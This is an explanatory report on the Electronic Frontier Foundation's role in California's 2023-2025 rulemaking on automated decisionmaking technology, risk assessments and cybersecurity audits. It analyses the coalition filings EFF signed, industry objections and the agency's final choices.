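# EFF on the California Privacy Protection Agency's automated decisionmaking rules

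## What are California's automated decision rules, and how did EFF take part?

California's automated decision rules are state regulations on how businesses may use software, known as automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or which tenant to accept. A business that uses ADMT must tell people so, answer their questions about how it was used on them and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote the rules between 2023 and 2025 as part of a package that also covers risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. The package took effect on 1 January 2026, but the ADMT requirements begin on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US nonprofit that defends civil liberties in digital technology, took part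 mainly by signing letters with unions, consumer groups and other civil liberties organizations.

### The law and the agency

The rules are based on the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), which gives Californians rights over the personal information that businesses hold about them, such as the right to correct it or stop its sale. Voters amended the act in November 2020 through Proposition 24, also called the California Privacy Rights Act. Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)* reports that the measure passed with 56.23 percent of the vote. Proposition 24 also created the California Privacy Protection Agency. According to CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, the agency has full authority to implement and enforce the CCPA. The Governor, the Attorney General and the legislature appoint its five board members.

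Voters left the agency to write the ADMT rules and gave it one sentence of instructions, which CPPA's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) reprints in full. The sentence requires rules on access and opt-out rights where businesses use ADMT, including for profiling, which means the automated evaluation of a person, such as predicting someone's performance at work. A business answering an access request must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely outcome for the person. The sentence does not define ADMT, list the decisions that matter or mention exceptions. The agency had to settle those questions itself, and most of the later disputes were over how it did so.

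Under a neighboring provision, businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant risk to privacy or security must carry out a cybersecurity audit every year and regularly submit risk assessments to the agency. Commenters number these provisions differently. ACLU California Action's *Comments on Proposed Risk Assessments and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2025), joint comments that EFF signed, cite section 1798.185(a)(15) and (16) of the Civil Code, while another commenter, in a file of comments that the CPPA (2025) published, cites (a)(14) and (15) for the same text.

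The agency had to write the rules. Drew Liebert, a board member, told colleagues in May 2025 that voters had ordered all three sets and that the work had not "somehow been an optional exercise", according to the transcript in CPPA's *Board Meeting* (2025). The permitted scope of the rules was less settled. EFF and its co-signers argued in the February 2025 comments that the statute's list of topics is expressly not exhaustive, and that the agency may make any rule that furthers the act's purposes, including control over how businesses *use* information once they have it. They also cited the privacy right that Californians added to their constitution in 1972. The commenter with the newer section numbers instead stressed that a California regulation is invalid if it conflicts with its statute.

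The *Joint Letter to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Worker Protections* (2024) notes that the CCPA covers employees, independent contractors and job applicants, so workers can have privacy rights against an employer much as customers have them against a store. In March 2024 it was the only comprehensive privacy law in the United States that covered workers as well as customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unions Look to Sway California Privacy Agency on Worker AI Rules* (2024). That is why unions appear so often alongside EFF in this history. Technology companies still dislike the law's coverage of workers. Bloomberg Law's *Top Tech Firms Oppose California Employee Data Privacy Rules* reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and Oracle among others, has told the agency that employers have legitimate needs for data that differ from those of consumer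 businesses.

### The basic terms

The main dispute in the rulemaking was whether the definition of ADMT should cover software that helps a person decide or only software that takes the person's place. The agency's December 2023 draft defined ADMT as any system, software or process that runs computations on personal information to make a decision, carry one out or "facilitate human decisionmaking", even if the computation is only one part of a larger system. If a large property company used a program to score every rental applicant from 1 to 100, and an employee looked at the score before choosing a tenant, the program would fit this definition because it helps the employee decide. Under the narrower definition, the program might not be covered, and the company would then owe the applicant nothing under the ADMT rules.

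The ADMT rules apply to *significant decisions*, such as accepting or refusing a tenant. The November 2024 text listed decisions on lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, work, healthcare and essential goods such as groceries. A music app's choice of the next song would not qualify.

The *opt-out right* lets an applicant tell the company to judge the application without the program. Under the December 2023 draft, a company that received the request before automated processing began could not start it, and one that received the request later had at most 15 business days to stop. The *access right* lets a rejected applicant ask how the program was involved. Under the November 2024 text, the company had to explain how the program's logic applied to that person and which key parameters affected the score.

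The *human appeal exception* lets the company refuse the opt-out. To use it, the company must let people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision, such as a manager who rereads the application.

The other two parts of the package concern reviews of the company's own practices. In a *risk assessment*, the company weighs in writing the privacy risks of scoring applicants against the benefits. A *cybersecurity audit* checks the company's security each year, for example whether outsiders could get at the bank statements applicants have uploaded.

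### From first comments to final rules

The agency took preliminary comments from 10 February to 27 March 2023. Its published list, *Preliminary Rulemaking Activities on Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, and Automated Decisionmaking*, has 53 entries and six late ones, many from companies and trade associations. LAist reported that Ashkan Soltani, then the agency's executive director, said businesses and their representatives accounted for 90 percent of the comments on the draft rules before the agency held public sessions around the state in 2024.

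The agency then released a discussion draft of its ADMT rules on 27 November 2023, which together with earlier drafts on risk assessments and audits ran to 77 pages, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *California Shares Draft Rules on Audits, Assessments and Automated Decisionmaking*. The board took up revised drafts on 8 March 2024, and staff presented the rules at three public sessions that May. On 8 November the board sent the package into formal rulemaking. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Advances Regulations, Might Loosen Rules on Automated Decisions* reported that some members were already signaling that they wanted looser rules.

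The formal stage opened on 22 November 2024, when the agency published the November 2024 draft. CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology* lists the dates. Comments were first due on 14 January 2025, but the day before, the agency announced an extension to 19 February. It held online hearings on both the original and the new deadline. On 1 May the board voted 5-0 to put a revised text out for comment, according to Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Agency Provides 'More Time to Digest' Revised ADMT Draft* (2025). The agency released that narrowed text, the May 2025 draft, on 9 May and took comments until 2 June. It then decided not to make further substantive changes, as CPPA's *Draft California Privacy Protection Agency Final Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains.

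The board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025 in a 5-0 vote, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center reported with some disappointment (EPIC, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025) described the package as pared down after strong industry pushback. The Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state regulations, approved it on 22 September, and the agency announced the approval the next day in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (CPPA, 2025). Risk assessment duties began on 1 January 2026, but businesses need not send the agency their first submissions until 1 April 2028.

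### EFF's part

EFF neither supported nor opposed Proposition 24. In a post before the 2020 vote, EFF called it "a mixed bag of partial steps backwards and forwards". EFF wanted businesses to get people's consent before using their information, whereas the CCPA leaves it to people to object. It also wanted people to be able to sue businesses that broke the rules. It argued that a new agency was no substitute for these lawsuits, because no agency has the resources to pursue every violation and "every agency is at risk of excessive influence by businesses over enforcement decisions". The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that the ACLU of Northern California, later EFF's closest partner in the rulemaking, opposed the measure.

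EFF's post did not discuss automated decisions. The opt-out right that EFF later defended was weaker than the control it had wanted in 2020, since an opt-out protects only people who know about it and use it. But the statute referred to opt-outs, and the agency had to base its rules on the statute.

EFF led most visibly in August 2022, before the ADMT rulemaking began, when the agency was writing an earlier set of rules. *On Proposed Rulemaking Under the California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2022), a joint filing by eight groups, lists EFF first on its cover and Hayley Tsukayama of EFF as its first signer. The groups praised a draft rule that tied data collection to what an average consumer would expect. They objected to a provision on browser signals that automatically tell websites a person has opted out. As they read it, a business that posted certain privacy links could respond to such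 a signal with pop-ups, fees or worse service. They considered this the sort of manipulative design that the agency was trying to ban elsewhere in the same draft.

The eight groups also objected to how much the agency left to businesses' own judgment. A business could refuse a request as disproportionate effort after deciding for itself how much the request was worth to the consumer. It could also use almost any formula to price people's data, and the groups cited Amazon's offer of $10 for a palm print. These objections did not concern ADMT, but EFF raised the same concern about businesses assessing themselves in nearly everything it signed on the later rules.

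It is unclear whether EFF commented in early 2023. The agency's list has no entry under EFF's name, but EFF may be one of the unnamed signers of a joint filing listed under "Electronic Privacy Information Center et al."

EFF's part is better documented from 2024 on. The transcript of the November 2024 board meeting lists an EFF representative, Rin Alajaji, as a speaker (CPPA, 2024). EFF also signed the worker letter of 9 January 2025, a long set of proposed amendments that built on the February 2024 letter. In the last round of comments, two letters arrived on the same day. One was *Comments on Proposed Risk Assessments and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (Snow, Winters, Trujillo and colleagues, June 2025), written on behalf of seven privacy, consumer and civil rights groups.

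| Date | What EFF did | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August 2022 | Joint comments on the agency's earlier rules | Access Humboldt, ACLU California Action, Consumer Action, Consumer Federation of America, Media Alliance, Oakland Privacy, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse |
| 26 February 2024 | Letter on worker protections | 33 other organizations, mostly unions and worker groups |
| 8 November 2024 | Listed speaker at the board meeting | Rin Alajaji for EFF |
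| 9 January 2025 | Letter on the November 2024 draft, mainly about workers | 44 other organizations |
| 19 February 2025 | Joint comments on ADMT and risk assessments | ACLU of Northern California, ACLU California Action, Consumer Federation of America, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, EPIC |
| 15 April 2025 | Open letter urging the agency not to retreat | 27 other organizations |
| 1 May 2025 | Testimony to the board | Danielle Kando-Kaiser, for Consumer Reports and EFF |
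| 2 June 2025 | Joint letter on three changes in the May 2025 draft | The February 2025 signers and the Greenlining Institute |
| 2 June 2025 | Letter on workers and consumers | 40 other organizations |

The documents only partly show who drafted what. The clearest evidence is in the February 2025 comments, where ACLU California Action uses the first footnote to thank the Juelsgaard Intellectual Property and Innovation Clinic at Stanford Law School, and five named students, for help with "researching and writing these comments". The proposed definitions of significant decisions come from an earlier ACLU letter. Jacob Snow of the ACLU of Northern California signed the comments first, and Lee Tien, EFF's legislative director, signed last. This suggests that the ACLU led and EFF endorsed, though Tien or others at EFF may well have edited the text. Tien also signed the shorter June letter after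 Snow.

None of the worker letters names a drafter. TechEquity's *To the California Privacy Protection Agency* (2024), a post by one of the signers, mentions EFF and the UC Berkeley Labor Center only as fellow participants in the first letter. The two coalitions evidently shared drafts. The January 2025 letter and the February 2025 comments contain nearly identical passages, including a proposed procedure for challenging a company's risk assessment, and EFF and ACLU California Action signed both.

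The joint comments that EFF signed in 2025 made no recommendations on cybersecurity audits. EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) addressed audits, along with ADMT and risk assessments, in separate comments to the agency the same month (EPIC and CFA, 2025). In June 2024, EFF had joined EPIC, Consumer Reports and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse in comments to the agency, but those concerned a separate rulemaking on data brokers.

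There is no known EFF post about the ADMT rulemaking, so the public record of its views consists mainly of these joint filings. A request in one of them is good evidence that EFF supported it, but much weaker evidence that EFF came up with it or ranked it above the other requests.

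## Which decisions did EFF want covered, and what rights did it want people to have?

EFF wanted the rules to cover software that helps a person make an important decision, even when that person has the final say. It also wanted people to be able to refuse the use of such software, with few exceptions, and to learn how their own result compared with other people's. The February 2025 joint comments, *Comments on Proposed Risk Assessments and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, describe these requests most fully and respond to the November 2024 draft. The January 2025 worker letter makes many of the same requests and some different ones.

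### Software that helps a person decide

The California Privacy Protection Agency's December 2023 draft covered even software that did no more than "facilitate" a human decision. The November 2024 draft, *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), was narrower. It covered software that carried out a decision, replaced human decisionmaking or "substantially" facilitated it. To meet the last condition, the software's output had to be "a key factor" in the person's decision. The agency's example was a score that a human reviewer treats as a primary factor.

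Both drafts cover the property company's program if employees mostly go by the rental score. If company policy lists the score as one of eight things to consider, the 2023 draft still covers the program, but under the 2024 draft the company can conclude that the score is not a key factor. It then does not have to give the applicant notice, a way to opt out or an explanation.

The signers expected businesses to do this. They argued that a company could describe its software as one input among many while informally letting employees know it was the one to trust. Senior managers far removed from the decisions would then determine that the software was not a key factor. The signers quoted board member Alastair Mactaggart, who had warned in March 2024 that a small loophole "ends up being something you can drive a truck through".

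The January 2025 letter added that a company that classifies itself as outside the rules need not tell anyone it uses the tool, so neither workers nor the agency would know there was anything to challenge. This is the stronger argument because it does not depend on bad faith, since an honest company that misjudges the role of its software is just as hard to catch.

Industry groups thought even the 2024 definition was far too broad. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, objected that it would "cover virtually any software" and wanted it limited to technology that affects people's privacy. In *NetChoice Comment to the California Privacy Protection Agency*, written for a technology trade association, Lilly warned that vague definitions could reach everyday tools like spreadsheets. Another commenter cited the dictionary to argue that "automated" means without human control, which would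 exclude software that only helps a person decide.

The spreadsheet objection was partly right. The agency had exempted spreadsheets, calculators, databases and spam filters, but only if businesses did not use them to make or substantially facilitate a decision. It counted a spreadsheet as ADMT if a business used it to run regressions on its best managers' data, then found junior employees with the same traits and promoted them. It did not count a spreadsheet that a manager used to add up colleagues' scores for each employee.

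TechFreedom's objection overstated the effect on businesses, though. Even if a technology met the definition, the ADMT rules imposed duties on a business only if it used the technology for a significant decision, for "extensive profiling" (such as systematically observing workers or public places) or to train certain kinds of ADMT.

The signers proposed replacing the definition with one from the State Administrative Manual, the rulebook for California's own agencies. It covers a computational process that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, if people use the output "to assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking" and it materially affects someone. The version they quoted excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, calculators and databases. This definition would have addressed much of the complaint about ordinary software while still covering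 tools that only assist human decisions.

In one respect, however, the signers' text was weaker than the agency's. Its exclusions had no conditions, whereas the agency's draft barred businesses from using an exempt tool to get around the rules. The signers also seem to have quoted an outdated version of the state's definition. The California Department of General Services' *January 2025 Revision Summary* (2025) includes this definition among four that the state updated that month, and the revised text in the department's *Definitions* (2025) has no list of exclusions. The exclusions still appear in a state law on the government's own systems.

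That law also offers a rough test of whether the wording "assist or replace" would have stopped users from classifying their systems as exempt. It requires a yearly inventory of the state's "high-risk" systems, meaning those that assist or replace human decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In the first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 state agencies responded and none reported such a system. The department's next inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six in use.

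Some of the six were not new. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reported that the corrections department had used one of them, the inmate assessment tool COMPAS, for at least a decade. Six other agencies reported high-risk systems, then withdrew those reports after deciding that the systems did not meet the definition.

The wide wording left state agencies plenty of room to decide that it did not apply to them, even though they lack a company's commercial reasons to avoid regulation and the inventory covers only high-risk systems. When checking entries, the California Department of Technology asked, among other things, whether the output led to an immediate decision or fed into a more comprehensive review, which is close to asking whether the output was a key factor.

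### Which decisions count as significant

The November 2024 draft gave detailed examples of significant decisions only for education and work. The signers asked the agency to add examples in three more areas:

- **Housing:** screening or monitoring tenants, valuing homes, underwriting mortgages, deciding access to home insurance, and setting the price or conditions of housing.
- **Healthcare:** diagnosis and treatment, health-risk assessments by insurers, predictions of addiction, suicide or violence, and the allocation of care in public insurance.
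- **Criminal justice:** pretrial detention and bail, sentencing, parole, probation, the deployment of police, and conditions in prison.

The housing examples would have settled whether the rules covered the rental score. The criminal justice examples fit the rules less well. The ACLU letter behind the list was about the state government's use of generative AI, but the agency's rules do not apply to government bodies. The agency's own example of a criminal justice decision was the posting of bail bonds, which is a private business.

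The signers also pointed out in the comments that vendors who sell software to governments are businesses and so fall within the rules. It is still unclear how a defendant could use a vendor's opt-out when the court relies on the software. The agency dropped criminal justice from the list in 2025.

### The opt-out right and its exceptions

Under the November 2024 draft, people could opt out of ADMT for significant decisions, extensive profiling and training. A business could refuse in three situations:

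1. The software was necessary for security, fraud prevention or physical safety, and the business used it only for that.
2. The software made a significant decision, and the business relied on the human appeal exception.
3. The business used the software for admissions, hiring, assigning work, setting pay, or profiling workers or students, and the software passed four tests. It had to be necessary for that purpose, serve only that purpose, work as intended and not discriminate against protected groups.

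Landlords and lenders could not use the third route. The property company would have had to offer an appeal or show that it was preventing fraud or protecting someone's safety. An employer screening job applicants could skip the appeal if its software passed the four tests.

The February comments asked the agency to delete the human appeal exception, which had not been in the 2023 draft. They predicted that companies would add a layer of human review, stop offering opt-outs and have the reviewers approve the software's decisions "en masse".

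Six weeks earlier, EFF had signed a letter that proposed keeping the exception but making it stricter. The reviewer could not have taken part in the original decision, would need training and enough time, and could not be punished for overturning the software's decision. For hiring, firing, discipline and pay, a person would have to evaluate the worker independently before the decision, and the company would have to answer an appeal within two weeks instead of the 45 to 90 days in the draft. The two requests are compatible if the stricter exception was a fallback, but neither filing describes it that way.

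The signers' main worry about the four tests was the word "necessary". They expected businesses to call software necessary whenever it saved money. For example, a university might claim it needs ADMT to sort applications. The signers argued that such software may be cheaper but is not necessary, because universities sorted thousands of applications by hand for decades, and Harvard received more than 14,000 in 1981. They made the same argument about warehouse systems that track every minute of a worker's "time off task", since companies delivered packages quickly before those systems existed.

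The university example is weak in practice because the rules exempt government bodies and many nonprofits, including most well-known universities. But its reasoning closely matches a test that the agency had already written and dropped. The 2023 draft let a business refuse an opt-out if it needed the software to provide something the customer had requested and had no reasonable alternative. CPPA presumed an alternative existed if anyone in the industry used one or ever had.

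A business could rebut that presumption by showing that the alternative would be futile, would be less valid, reliable and fair, or would cause extreme hardship. An example of futility was screening thousands of résumés by hand for a job starting the same day. The test also allowed for the possibility, which the signers did not address, that the older human method was less fair than the software. They asked for "clear standards" on necessity but did not ask for this test to be restored.

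They objected to the other tests more briefly:

- **Works as intended:** The draft gave no criteria. Some emotion recognition systems claim to be about 75 to 80 percent accurate, and the signers could not tell whether that would be enough. They asked for an objective standard but did not propose one.
- **Serves only that purpose:** A business had to document that its software worked and did not discriminate, but not that it was necessary or had a single purpose. The signers wanted evidence on all four points, partly so that the agency could see how often businesses relied on the exceptions.
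- **Does not discriminate:** The February comments raise no separate objection. The January letter's signers thought the test added nothing, because the risk assessment rules already dealt with discrimination, and they wanted the whole third route deleted.

### Do human reviewers defer to software?

The case against both the "key factor" test and the human appeal exception depends on the claim that people tend to follow software's recommendations. The February comments support this claim with two news articles. A Scientific American article discusses scientists' trust in AI, and a ScienceAlert article describes a tendency to rely more on algorithms "as a task gets harder". The signers reasoned that hiring, firing and parole decisions are hard, so people making them are likely to defer to software. This inference is plausible, but neither article is direct evidence about employers or lenders.

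The inference is also weaker for appeals than for first decisions. An employee who glances at a rental score has little reason to doubt it, whereas someone hearing an appeal knows that the applicant disputes the result and must consider any new information the applicant sends. But that reviewer works for the company whose decision is under appeal, and may hesitate to overturn it whether or not they trust the software. The January letter's protections for reviewers address this problem, which the February comments barely discuss.

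EFF took a similar view of human review in a February 2026 post about the harms and benefits of AI, writing that studies have shown that a human "in the loop" does not adequately correct for AI bias. People may defer to the software, it said, and a biased person can accept the output when it suits their prejudices and override it when it does not. If biased people do this, even frequent overrides would not prove that human review is working.

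Human review varies widely among the tools in the state inventory. According to the California Department of Technology, corrections staff can override COMPAS and are trained never to rely on its score alone, though the entry does not give the number of overrides. A second tool predicts whether a person will be arrested for a felony within three years of release, and anyone with its highest score is barred from the state's community reentry programs. The corrections department cannot change these scores when the tool generates them automatically. To appeal, a person must go to the county that reported the criminal history. A business with that process would not have qualified for the human appeal exception, because its reviewer could not overturn anything.

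Neither the February comments nor the January letter asked for businesses to report how often their reviewers overturned a decision. Such figures would not have been conclusive, but a company whose reviewers upheld nearly every decision could have been asked to explain why.

### Advertising

The November 2024 draft let people opt out of behavioral advertising, or ads chosen based on a person's past activity, with no exceptions. The signers wanted to keep that right. The statute already lets people opt out of ads based on their activity across different companies' sites. The draft also covered ads that a company targets using activity on its own sites. The signers argued that without this addition, large platforms such as Meta, Google and Amazon could keep targeting people who did not want it.

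To show the harms of targeted ads, the signers cited the federal housing department's 2019 charge of housing discrimination against Facebook, now Meta, over its ad targeting. They also cited research that products in targeted ads are often worse and more expensive, and reports of lenders and investment schemes that sought out vulnerable people. The Federal Trade Commission has advised people to check whether they can opt out of targeted ads, and the FBI has recommended ad blockers.

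Much of this evidence concerns ads that outsiders place on big platforms. The draft's definition also seems to cover, for example, a shop that advertises its own boots to people who have looked at boots on its site. The evidence is weaker support for an opt-out from that kind of advertising. Lilly argued that the rules would hurt consumers by undermining effective advertising. The agency removed the provision in 2025.

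### Explanations and trade secrets

The access right in the November 2024 draft covered the software's logic and key parameters, its output about a person, how the business used that output and what part any human played. The draft said a business "may" also show how the output compared with other people's. The signers wanted to make this mandatory by changing "may" to "shall".

They explained why using the example of rental applicants. Someone with a high credit score who learns that the software rated them a "high risk" can ask the landlord to check its information. A Black applicant who scored in the 99th percentile for "rentability" and was still turned down might have grounds for a discrimination claim, but would not know it from the score alone.

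The proposed wording might not have helped the second applicant. The signers kept the agency's example of an adequate comparison, which listed the five most common results and the share of people who received each. That works for software that sorts people into "low", "medium" and "high" risk. If scores run from 1 to 100, the five most common could leave out most applicants and would not show an applicant's percentile.

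A business might also refuse to explain its software on the ground that the details are a trade secret, which the CCPA allows in some cases. The signers asked the agency to make businesses substantiate such claims, and to reject them in four situations:

- The information is public or easy to find out.
- The business has not made reasonable efforts to protect it, for example with confidentiality agreements.
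- The information is valuable, but its value does not come from being secret.
- The business has behaved improperly in a directly related matter, even if it broke no law.

The first three restate existing trade secret law. The fourth goes further because a business could lose protection for information that otherwise qualifies as a trade secret. To show the harm secrecy can do, the signers cited the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing withheld information about the plane's automated flight control system after a crash in 2018, purportedly because it was a trade secret, and the same system caused a second crash in 2019.

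### What the worker letters added

The worker letter of February 2024 set out principles and did not comment on specific wording. Its signers wanted the rules to cover every important decision about workers, including schedules, productivity targets and discipline as well as hiring. They argued that software that assists a manager can do as much harm as software that replaces one. They also wanted workers to learn what data went into a decision. Some employers, for example, evaluate staff using customer ratings, which can reflect prejudice about race or accent. The signers acknowledged that "common sense and feasibility" would have to shape any opt-out at work, a concession absent from the later filings.

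The January 2025 letter proposed amendments based on these principles. One concerned the exception for security, fraud and safety, which the February comments hardly discuss. The signers feared that businesses would misuse the exception by treating software errors as evidence of dishonesty, as when a gig platform suspends a driver for fraud because its facial recognition failed to recognize them. They wanted the use of ADMT to be "strictly necessary" and proportionate, and anyone accused of fraud to receive the details in writing and a chance to appeal.

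Other amendments would have let a union or other representative request an explanation on a worker's behalf, as the draft already allowed for opt-outs. The draft also required businesses to tell people about their access right within 15 business days of certain adverse decisions, including firing, demotion and pay cuts. The signers asked the agency to add discipline and changes to hours or shifts to this list. The draft required this notice for rejected tenants but not for rejected job applicants, and the signers did not ask the agency to add applicants.

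## What did EFF want risk assessments to achieve, and could the agency require it?

EFF wanted risk assessments to stop harmful uses of personal information, and wanted the agency to be able to overrule businesses that judged their own practices too leniently. Risk assessments can protect even people who never use their opt-out or access rights, because businesses must complete them whether or not anyone complains. In the February 2025 *Comments on Proposed Risk Assessments and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, EFF and five other groups asked for a fuller yearly report to the agency, a procedure for challenging a business's conclusions, and bans on four uses of software.

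The statute supports the challenge procedure fairly well. Its support for the bans is less clear, and three of the four bans mainly concern decisions by government bodies, which the CCPA does not regulate.

### Risk assessments in the November 2024 draft

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) required a risk assessment before a business did any of the following:

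- sold or shared personal information
- processed sensitive information, such as ethnicity or precise location, except for routine payroll and benefits
- used ADMT for a significant decision or extensive profiling
- used personal information to train certain kinds of ADMT or artificial intelligence

A property company that scores rental applicants would have had to write down its specific purpose, the minimum information it needed, the logic of the program and its plans for the scores. "To improve our services" would have been too vague. The company would also have had to identify the benefits and the harms, which could include discrimination, higher prices and emotional distress. Profit would have counted as a benefit, to be estimated when possible. The company would have had to list its safeguards and name the people who approved the assessment, including whoever decided whether to go ahead.

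The company could not use the program if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits to consumers, the business, other stakeholders and the public. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) justified this ban by citing the CCPA, which gives risk assessments the goal of "restricting or prohibiting" such processing.

The company kept the full assessment and had to hand it over within 10 business days if the agency or the Attorney General asked. Each year it also had to send the agency an abridged version of any new or updated assessment, covering the activity that triggered the assessment, its purpose, the categories of information and the safeguards. The agency removed both the ban and the abridged version in 2025, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

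### A fuller yearly report

The signers objected that the abridged version left out the weighing of risks against benefits. The agency might learn that the property company used eviction records to score applicants, but not why the company considered the harm acceptable. They asked the agency to restore a requirement from the December 2023 draft to explain in plain language why the harms, after safeguards, did or did not outweigh the benefits. They argued that without this explanation, the agency would have to request the full assessment just to make a preliminary check, which would waste both sides' time.

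The request was modest, and the signers slightly overstated the gap by listing only three of the four items and leaving out safeguards. If a company promises to test its program for racial bias, the agency at least learns what kind of harm the company has in mind, but not how serious the harm is or what the company gains.

A bigger problem was that even the full assessment might not have contained the explanation. The draft required businesses to determine whether the risks outweighed the benefits, and to record the benefits, the harms, the safeguards and whether they would go ahead. No item on its list required them to explain how they had weighed the benefits against the harms. The signers assumed the full version contained this analysis and asked only for a summary of it. Asking for the explanation in both versions would have been safer.

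In every summary, the business would also have concluded that the benefits justified the risks, because it did not have to submit an assessment for a use it had decided against. The explanations could still have helped the agency choose which businesses to investigate, since a vague or formulaic one would be a reason to request the full assessment.

### A procedure for challenging a business

The signers also wanted the agency to be able to reject a business's conclusion that the benefits of a use outweigh its harms. Their example was a business that certifies this for a use that is only marginally profitable but could seriously harm people looking for housing or work. They proposed a procedure for such cases.

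Suppose the property company's program rejects many good tenants because of errors in old eviction records, and saves the company only a little staff time. The company decides that the benefits are greater and starts scoring applicants. Under the signers' proposal, the agency would proceed as follows:

1. It reviews the assessment. If it has "any cause" to doubt the company's conclusion, it can demand more documents, such as evidence of how often the records are wrong.
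2. If the documents give it probable cause to believe that the benefits do not outweigh the costs, it can hold a hearing under the CCPA's existing enforcement provisions.
3. If it finds a violation, it can order the company to restrict the program, perhaps by excluding eviction records, or to stop using it.

It is unclear how much this would have added while the draft still contained its own ban. The California Privacy Protection Agency planned to use the assessments in enforcement. It noted in its statement of reasons that businesses had to keep them for at least five years, matching the period in which it could bring a case. In their discussion of trade secrets, the signers pointed out that the agency could already hold a hearing if it had probable cause to believe someone had violated the statute. They cited the section containing the ban only as a source of the duty to weigh costs and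 benefits, and did not discuss the ban.

The procedure would still have settled the important question of what happens when a company completes its assessment honestly but reaches a conclusion that the agency considers wrong. The signers' text made clear that the agency could then substitute its own judgment. That power would have mattered much more without the ban.

But the signers' wording went further than the statute. The statute's goal is to restrict processing when the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits, whereas the signers would have let the agency act whenever the benefits did not outweigh the "costs". If the two sides were equal, the agency could stop the processing under the signers' test but not under the statute's. "Costs" is also broader than risks to privacy. The signers may not have intended either change, but both gave opponents grounds to say that the procedure exceeded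 the law.

The example was also easy to judge because the business gained so little. The statute counts benefits to the business, so a highly profitable program is harder to reject even if it does the same harm. Neither the draft nor the signers proposed a way to compare a company's profit with a family's loss of an apartment. Profit is also usually easier to measure than harm. The agency acknowledged that the main benefits of its own rules were "not immediately calculable into dollars and cents".

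The procedure would usually have started after the harm had begun. A business had to complete an assessment before starting a new use, but its first submission to the agency was not due until 24 months after the rules took effect. The agency could request a full assessment sooner, but it would first need a reason to look at that company. Complaints from applicants could have provided one, but the proposed procedure gave applicants no formal role, and the draft did not require businesses to publish their assessments.

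The agency had heard the concern that assessments would become mere paperwork. In its statement of reasons, it responded mainly by holding people inside the business accountable through a record of who reviewed and approved each assessment. That may make an executive more careful, but it does little about a company whose managers all agree that a harmful use is worth the money, which is the case the signers' proposal addressed.

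### The proposed bans

For four uses of software, the signers did not want to leave the outcome to individual assessments. They asked the agency to ban:

- **Predictive policing**, which uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it.
- **Emotion recognition**, which tries to infer people's feelings from signals such as facial expressions.
- **Facial and biometric surveillance for government**, such as software that identifies people from camera footage.
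- **Use in child-welfare proceedings**, where software may predict which families pose a risk to their children.

The signers argued that all four carried too high a risk of discrimination, and that the draft mostly subjected such uses to more "internal deliberation and paperwork". If the agency would not ban them, the signers wanted people to have a right to opt out, with no exceptions.

The agency's draft treated emotion recognition as risky but permissible. In one example, an employer that used the technology in job interviews would have to do a risk assessment. The draft also required businesses to make sure such technology worked as intended and did not discriminate. The signers thought the technology was too unreliable to use at all, because the link between facial expressions and emotions is weak and experts have not adequately studied how it varies across cultures.

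If the signers were right, an honest test should often have kept the technology out of use even without a ban. A ban, though, would not have depended on businesses to test their own products honestly. The evidence in the comments is mostly about faces, but the proposed ban was not limited to them. Another of the agency's examples was a company that analyzed employees' emotions on customer service calls, presumably from their voices or words.

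The ban on emotion recognition also best fits a law about businesses, since private employers use the technology. The other three bans mainly concern police departments, courts and child-welfare agencies, so the case for them rests on the signers' point that vendors to governments are businesses.

Some vendors to government agencies count as businesses under the CCPA. The definition covers for-profit companies, above certain thresholds, that decide alone or with others why and how to process personal information. A company that builds its own database of faces and sells searches to the police makes those decisions, so the agency has a good argument for regulating it. A company that only analyzes a county's child-welfare records on the county's instructions may not meet the definition for that work. If county employees build the software themselves, there is no vendor to regulate.

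The bans could therefore have made some systems harder for governments to buy, but could not have forbidden a judge or caseworker from using a score. That might still have prevented a good deal of harm, because many public bodies buy software they could not easily build. The signers' evidence for this was mixed. They cited research on vendors' role in child welfare, but the two wrongful arrests they mentioned when discussing predictive policing involved facial recognition. One of their examples of emotion recognition was a European border project, and another was a classroom product they thought "might" reach public schools.

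### The dispute over authority

In *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the agency was turning a privacy law into general AI regulation. It complained of more than 45 pages of ADMT rules on topics like bias, explanations and model training. The Chamber thought the risk assessments resembled the impact assessments in Europe's and Colorado's AI laws more than they resembled privacy reviews, partly because businesses had to describe a program's logic and output. It said that Proposition 24 did not mention artificial intelligence and that the agency should remove every reference to AI.

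CalChamber also objected that five unelected board members were adopting policies that elected officials had rejected. In 2024 the legislature considered a bill requiring impact assessments for automated decisions, removed the agency's oversight role from it, and did not enact it. CalChamber cited board member Alastair Mactaggart, whose warning about loopholes EFF's side had quoted. Mactaggart, who had helped draft Proposition 24, told the board that automated decisionmaking was "just a tool" and that the drafters had deliberately left it out of the risk assessment provision.

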